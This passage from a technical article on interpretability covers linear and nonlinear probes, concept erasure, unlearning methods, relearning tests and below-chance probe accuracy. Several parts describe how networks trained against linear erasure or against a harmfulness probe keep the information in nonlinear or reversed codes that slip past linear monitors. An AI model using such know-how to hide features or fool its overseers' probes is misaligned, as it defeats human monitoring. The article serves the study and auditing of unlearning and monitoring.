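and |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), so four ReLU units are enough to turn the product into an ordinary linear feature for the next layer.

A linear probe can find the product if the researcher holds one sign fixed. Among the examples with a = +1, the label equals b, so a probe fitted on those examples alone scores 100%. The difficulty is knowing which feature to hold fixed. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) describes a check of this kind, which fits a separate linear probe within each class of the model's task. It reports that low linear readability overall did not generally mean low readability within each class.

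Fitting a nonlinear probe is more direct, but different kinds of nonlinear probe can differ in accuracy on the same activations. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) tested several kinds after using its own method to erase a concept from the activations. On one dataset, a small neural network reached 52.9% accuracy and a nearest-neighbour classifier reached 57.3%, compared with 50.1% for always guessing the most common class.

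### Training under repeated linear erasure

Models can learn codes like this during training. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, trained a small network on a task in which one input variable was useful but unwanted. Throughout training, they deleted the direction that linearly encoded this variable at one layer. When they updated the deletion often enough, a linear probe could explain at most 1.4% of the variable's variance, so by that measure the variable had been removed.

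The network's behaviour showed that it was still using the unwanted variable. The researchers had designed the task, so they could calculate that no model could exceed an accuracy of 0.652 without the variable. The network scored 0.80, close to the 0.806 possible with it. A nonlinear probe explained 99% of the variance, and the network's code was roughly the product of the variable and the other inputs.

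The behavioural comparison also shows whether a network can use the information, which a nonlinear probe can't show. In a second version of the network, without the nonlinear block above the deletion, a nonlinear probe still explained 93% of the variance, but task accuracy fell to 0.50. Both networks had the information in their activations, but only the first, which kept the block, could use it. Outside a toy task, nobody knows the exact ceiling on accuracy without the variable, but a reference model trained without it gives an estimate.

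These numbers come from a single training run. A similar pattern appeared in DINOv2, a much larger image model, when the researchers trained it to classify birds while applying LEACE to the background (land or water) at one layer. At that layer, a refitted linear probe for the background had an AUROC of 0.59, while a nonlinear probe had one above 0.98. Linear probes worked again two layers later, so fitting them to the next few layers is a simple way to look for information that a linear probe misses at the edited layer.

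In most of Fel and colleagues' larger experiments, however, refitted linear probes still worked. After they trained language models to avoid harmful answers, a nonlinear probe for harmfulness outperformed the linear one by only 0.02 to 0.04. Those experiments penalised the behaviour rather than deleting directions, so nonlinear codes may mainly be a problem when training continues with a linear erasure in place.

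### Models whose contents are known

To find out how far to trust a probe, a researcher can test it on models that certainly do or don't contain the feature. Kaleem (2026), in *Compared to What?*, did this with 156 invented people, each with a birth city from a list of 12. The models had to forget 48 of these people and remember 60, and never learned about the other 48. Kaleem used two small language models, GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters) and Qwen3-0.6B-Base (596 million), and made three versions of each:

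- The *present* model learned all the cities except those of the 48 people it was never to learn about.
- The *absent* model had the same training without the 48 people to be forgotten. It serves as the reference model, and Kaleem trained three of them from different random seeds.
- The *suppressed* model is the present model after an unlearning method that could change only its upper blocks. Its activations below those blocks are identical to the present model's, so it still encodes the cities there, whatever it answers.

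Kaleem then applied three unlearning methods to the present model. NPO (negative preference optimisation) lowers the probability of the answers to be forgotten, with a limit on how strongly it does so. Gradient difference raises the model's error on the forget set while keeping it low on the retain set. The third method, RMU, shifts the model's activations.

A badly damaged model also forgets, so a fair comparison needs similar levels of forgetting and damage. Kaleem took the earliest checkpoint that met three conditions: accuracy of at most 15% on the forgotten people, accuracy on the retained people of at least 80% of the present model's, and perplexity on ordinary sentences (a measure of how poorly a model predicts text) of at most 1.2 times the present model's. Gradient difference never met all three. RMU met them only on Qwen3, and barely. NPO met them in two of three runs on GPT-2,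 but on Qwen3 Kaleem relaxed the perplexity limit to 1.35 times after the first attempts failed.

Each test gives every forgotten person a score, such as how well the probe predicts that person's city. The AUROC here is the chance that a random person scores higher in the tested model than in the absent one. At 0.5, the scores don't distinguish the two models.

Behaviour could not distinguish the suppressed models from the absent one. On the original questions and on reworded ones, the AUROC was between 0.51 and 0.58. The internal tests did much better:

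| Test | Suppressed | NPO | RMU (Qwen3 only) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.81–0.91 | 0.52–0.62 | 0.50–0.54 |
| Logit lens | 0.88–1.00 | 0.32–0.55 | 0.76 |
| Relearning gain | 0.65–0.80 | 0.58–0.69 | 0.82 |

The logit lens applies the model's own output layer to activations from the middle of the network to see what the model would answer at that point. To check for noise, Kaleem compared the absent models with one another, and their probe AUROCs stayed between 0.44 and 0.56.

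The 0.91 for linear probes is unsurprising, because it comes from a layer where the suppressed model's activations are the same as the present model's. The last-layer results, 0.81 to 0.89, are better evidence, because unlearning had changed at least one block below the probe.

Kaleem also tried a simpler measure, which counts a change as specific to the forgotten facts if activations for the forgotten people moved at least 1.5 times as far as those for the people the model never learned about. How far activations move is a poor guide to what they still encode, and the measure was wrong in both directions. On GPT-2, LEACE failed the test even though it removes all linear information about the city by design, and on Qwen3 a suppressed model passed.

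### Unlearned models that relearn quickly

The relearning test results contradicted the probe results, which suggested that NPO and RMU had erased the cities. On Qwen3, probe accuracy for the forgotten people's cities was 10% after RMU and 11% to 17% after NPO, compared with 10% for the absent model.

Kaleem fine-tuned each model on half of the forgotten people and measured how much its accuracy rose on the other half. Knowing one person's birth city hardly helps predict another's, so this training should barely improve accuracy for a model that never learned the second half. Kaleem compared each gain with the gain from fine-tuning on people the model had never learned about, to account for the general effects of further training. The unlearned models gained more than the absent model, which had never learned about the forgotten people.

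RMU is the clearer case, because its AUROC of 0.82 is as high as any suppressed model's. RMU changed only blocks 18 to 20 of Qwen3's 28, so everything below block 18 is the same as in the present model. Both probes were above the edit, at block 21 and the last block. RMU therefore resembles the suppressed models, and the logit lens still showed a partial trace of the answers in the middle layers. A linear probe below block 18 might well have decoded the cities.

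NPO changed every block, so it would be better evidence that knowledge can survive in the weights after it has left the activations. Kaleem suggests that the weights may stay close to those that stored the facts, as in the invented case where a block's gain is zero but its lookup table is intact. Kaleem's probes were all linear, so the activations may instead still hold the facts in a nonlinear code. The evidence is weaker here, though, because NPO's relearning scores on Qwen3 were only 0.58 to 0.61, and with 48 people an AUROC has a standard error of about 0.06 when there is no real difference. Kaleem also ran the relearning test on just one absent model, so the normal variation in its scores is unknown. However, the results for all five NPO models were in the same direction.

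Kaleem also expresses the gains on a scale from 0 (the "absent" model) to 1 (the "present" model). NPO scored 0.70 to 0.84 on Qwen3, and RMU scored 3.2. These figures are hard to interpret because the "present" model already answers almost every question correctly and has little left to gain.

The models are also small, and the facts are invented and one token long. Larger models may store ordinary knowledge in ways that unlearning affects differently.

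Other experiments show much larger differences in relearning speed. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) used chess models that had learned to respond to check and then unlearned the skill. When training resumed without examples of positions in check, the models that had unlearned the skill by gradient ascent reached a competence of 0.81 to 0.91 within 12 steps. The competence of models that had never trained on such examples changed by less than 0.03. Since the unlearned models did not learn the skill from the new training data, it must have survived in them.

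A relearning test can also help locate what survived. The speech models in *Lost but not erased* (2026) learned one language and then switched to another. They relearned the first language faster than control models, but lost most of this advantage when the researchers swapped their earliest layers with those of a control model.

Slow relearning does not prove that a feature was erased. Luo and colleagues found that, in an artificial grammar, longer fine-tuning made the deleted rules slower to relearn even while a probe could still read the symbols almost perfectly. At the level closest to the tokens, relearning took longer than learning from scratch because the model first had to undo the suppression.

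Fast relearning also needs a comparison. In *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, Rupa and Andy (2026) edited a small transformer to stop it from reciting a memorised string, then retrained it on that string. The model could recite it again after one to three steps, but a model that had never memorised the string might also learn it quickly. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) found that retraining on sentences with the same syntax as the forgotten material restored more of it than retraining on sentences about the same topic, so a control should use the same sentence patterns with different facts.

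### Answers less likely than if the model had never learned them

A test in *Compared to What?* needs only output probabilities. A model that never learned someone's birth city should not give the true city an especially low probability. On Qwen3, the absent model gave the correct city an average log-probability of −11.4 nats (natural-log units, in which a drop of 1 divides the probability by about 2.7). RMU's average was about 8 nats lower, NPO's was 23 to 46 nats lower, and the suppressed models' was almost 60 nats lower. Every unlearned model on both architectures scored an AUROC of 0.10 to 0.17 on this test, including those in which the probes detected no remaining knowledge.

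Part of the drop is general damage, because NPO also lowered the log-probability of correct answers by 10 to 17 nats for people the model had never learned about. But it fell further for the forgotten people in every unlearned model, and the intervals for this extra drop all exclude zero.

This shows that the model responds differently to the forgotten people than to strangers. It doesn't show that the model still contains information about their cities, because it may have learned to make every city unlikely after these names. The accuracies suggest this is at least part of the explanation. A model that had learned to make only the correct city unlikely would almost never choose that city, but several unlearned models chose it about 15% of the time, more often than the absent models did. Comparing the correct city with the other eleven for the same person would settle the question.

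Kaleem cites *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (Yang and Yeung, 2026) as having found the same gap, of about 2.8 nats, but the gap in that study is in the opposite direction. The models' prediction error was below the never-learned level, which means that they gave the correct answers too high a probability and so had retained some of the facts. (The "trained probes" in that study are the question phrasings used in training, not classifiers on activations.) A separate result in the study does agree with Kaleem, as gradient ascent and NPO raised the error on forgotten facts far above that of a retrained model. *The Unseen Threat* (2026) reports similar over-forgetting for two image-unlearning methods.

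This test would miss suppression of just the right strength. Yang and Yeung lowered the scores of the forgotten answers by a fixed amount without changing the model's knowledge. In 12 of 45 cases, the result passed every output-based test they had. They note that detecting this suppression would take a relearning test or access to the model's internals.

### Accuracy below chance

The malicious-intent probes with an AUROC below 0.10 still separated the two classes, but ranked them in reverse. Similarly, 0% accuracy on a binary label can indicate as much information as 100%, although a reader who expects erasure to lower accuracy might think the erasure had fully succeeded.

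Rupa and Andy came across this when they studied memorised text. They paired passages that a model had memorised, such as the opening of a software licence, with paraphrases that it had not. They fitted a probe to all pairs but one and tested it on the pair left out, so it could succeed only by detecting something that memorised passages have in common. They then trained the model to shrink the difference between the two kinds of text along the probe's direction. In Pythia-70M, a refitted probe at the last layer then got every held-out passage wrong. Rupa and Andy conclude that the training had reversed the encoding, and recommend reporting

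max(accuracy, 1 − accuracy).

This correction needs its own chance level, because it turns a score that is low by chance into a high one. If someone tosses a fair coin seven times, the more common side comes up 65.6% of the time on average. Taking the best of several layers inflates the score further. When Rupa and Andy shuffled the labels and took the best corrected score over five layers of Pythia-70M, one result in twenty was 92.9% or higher.

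Leaving examples out can also produce an accuracy of 0% when there is no general feature to detect. Suppose that training has made the average difference between memorised passages and their paraphrases zero, and that three pairs have differences of +1, +1 and −2 along some direction. A probe that follows the average difference in its training pairs then gets every held-out pair wrong:

| Held-out difference | Average of the other two | Probe's answer |
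|---|---|---|
| +1 | −0.5 | Wrong |
| +1 | −0.5 | Wrong |
| −2 | +1 | Wrong |

The same happens with any set of non-zero differences that add up to zero, because when one is left out, the others add up to its negative. Rupa and Andy's training pushes the differences towards zero on the same passages that they use for testing, so this effect may explain some of their below-chance results. It probably also explains why probes in Kaleem's study identified the city with 0% accuracy after LEACE, when guessing among 12 cities would give 8.3%. LEACE had equalised the class means over all the forgotten people, including those each probe was later tested on.

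Researchers in other fields have also encountered below-chance results. *Distributed Neural Processing Predictors of Multi-dimensional Properties of Affect*, a brain-imaging study, links below-chance accuracy to having few examples with many dimensions. It had 40 examples with 36,594 dimensions each. *Predicting malaria outbreaks from sea surface temperature variability* treats such results as a lack of predictive skill, because a forecaster could not have known from the training data to reverse the predictions.

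Researchers can check whether the reversal is real by testing the probe on new passages that were not used in the edit or to fit the probe. If its accuracy is still far below chance, the reversal is real. Fel and colleagues found a convincing case after training a language model for 400 updates against a harmfulness probe. On 1,000 held-out answers, the original probe's AUROC was 0.30. The leave-one-out effect cannot explain this result because they had fitted the probe before the training. Refitted linear probes scored 0.83 to 0.87.
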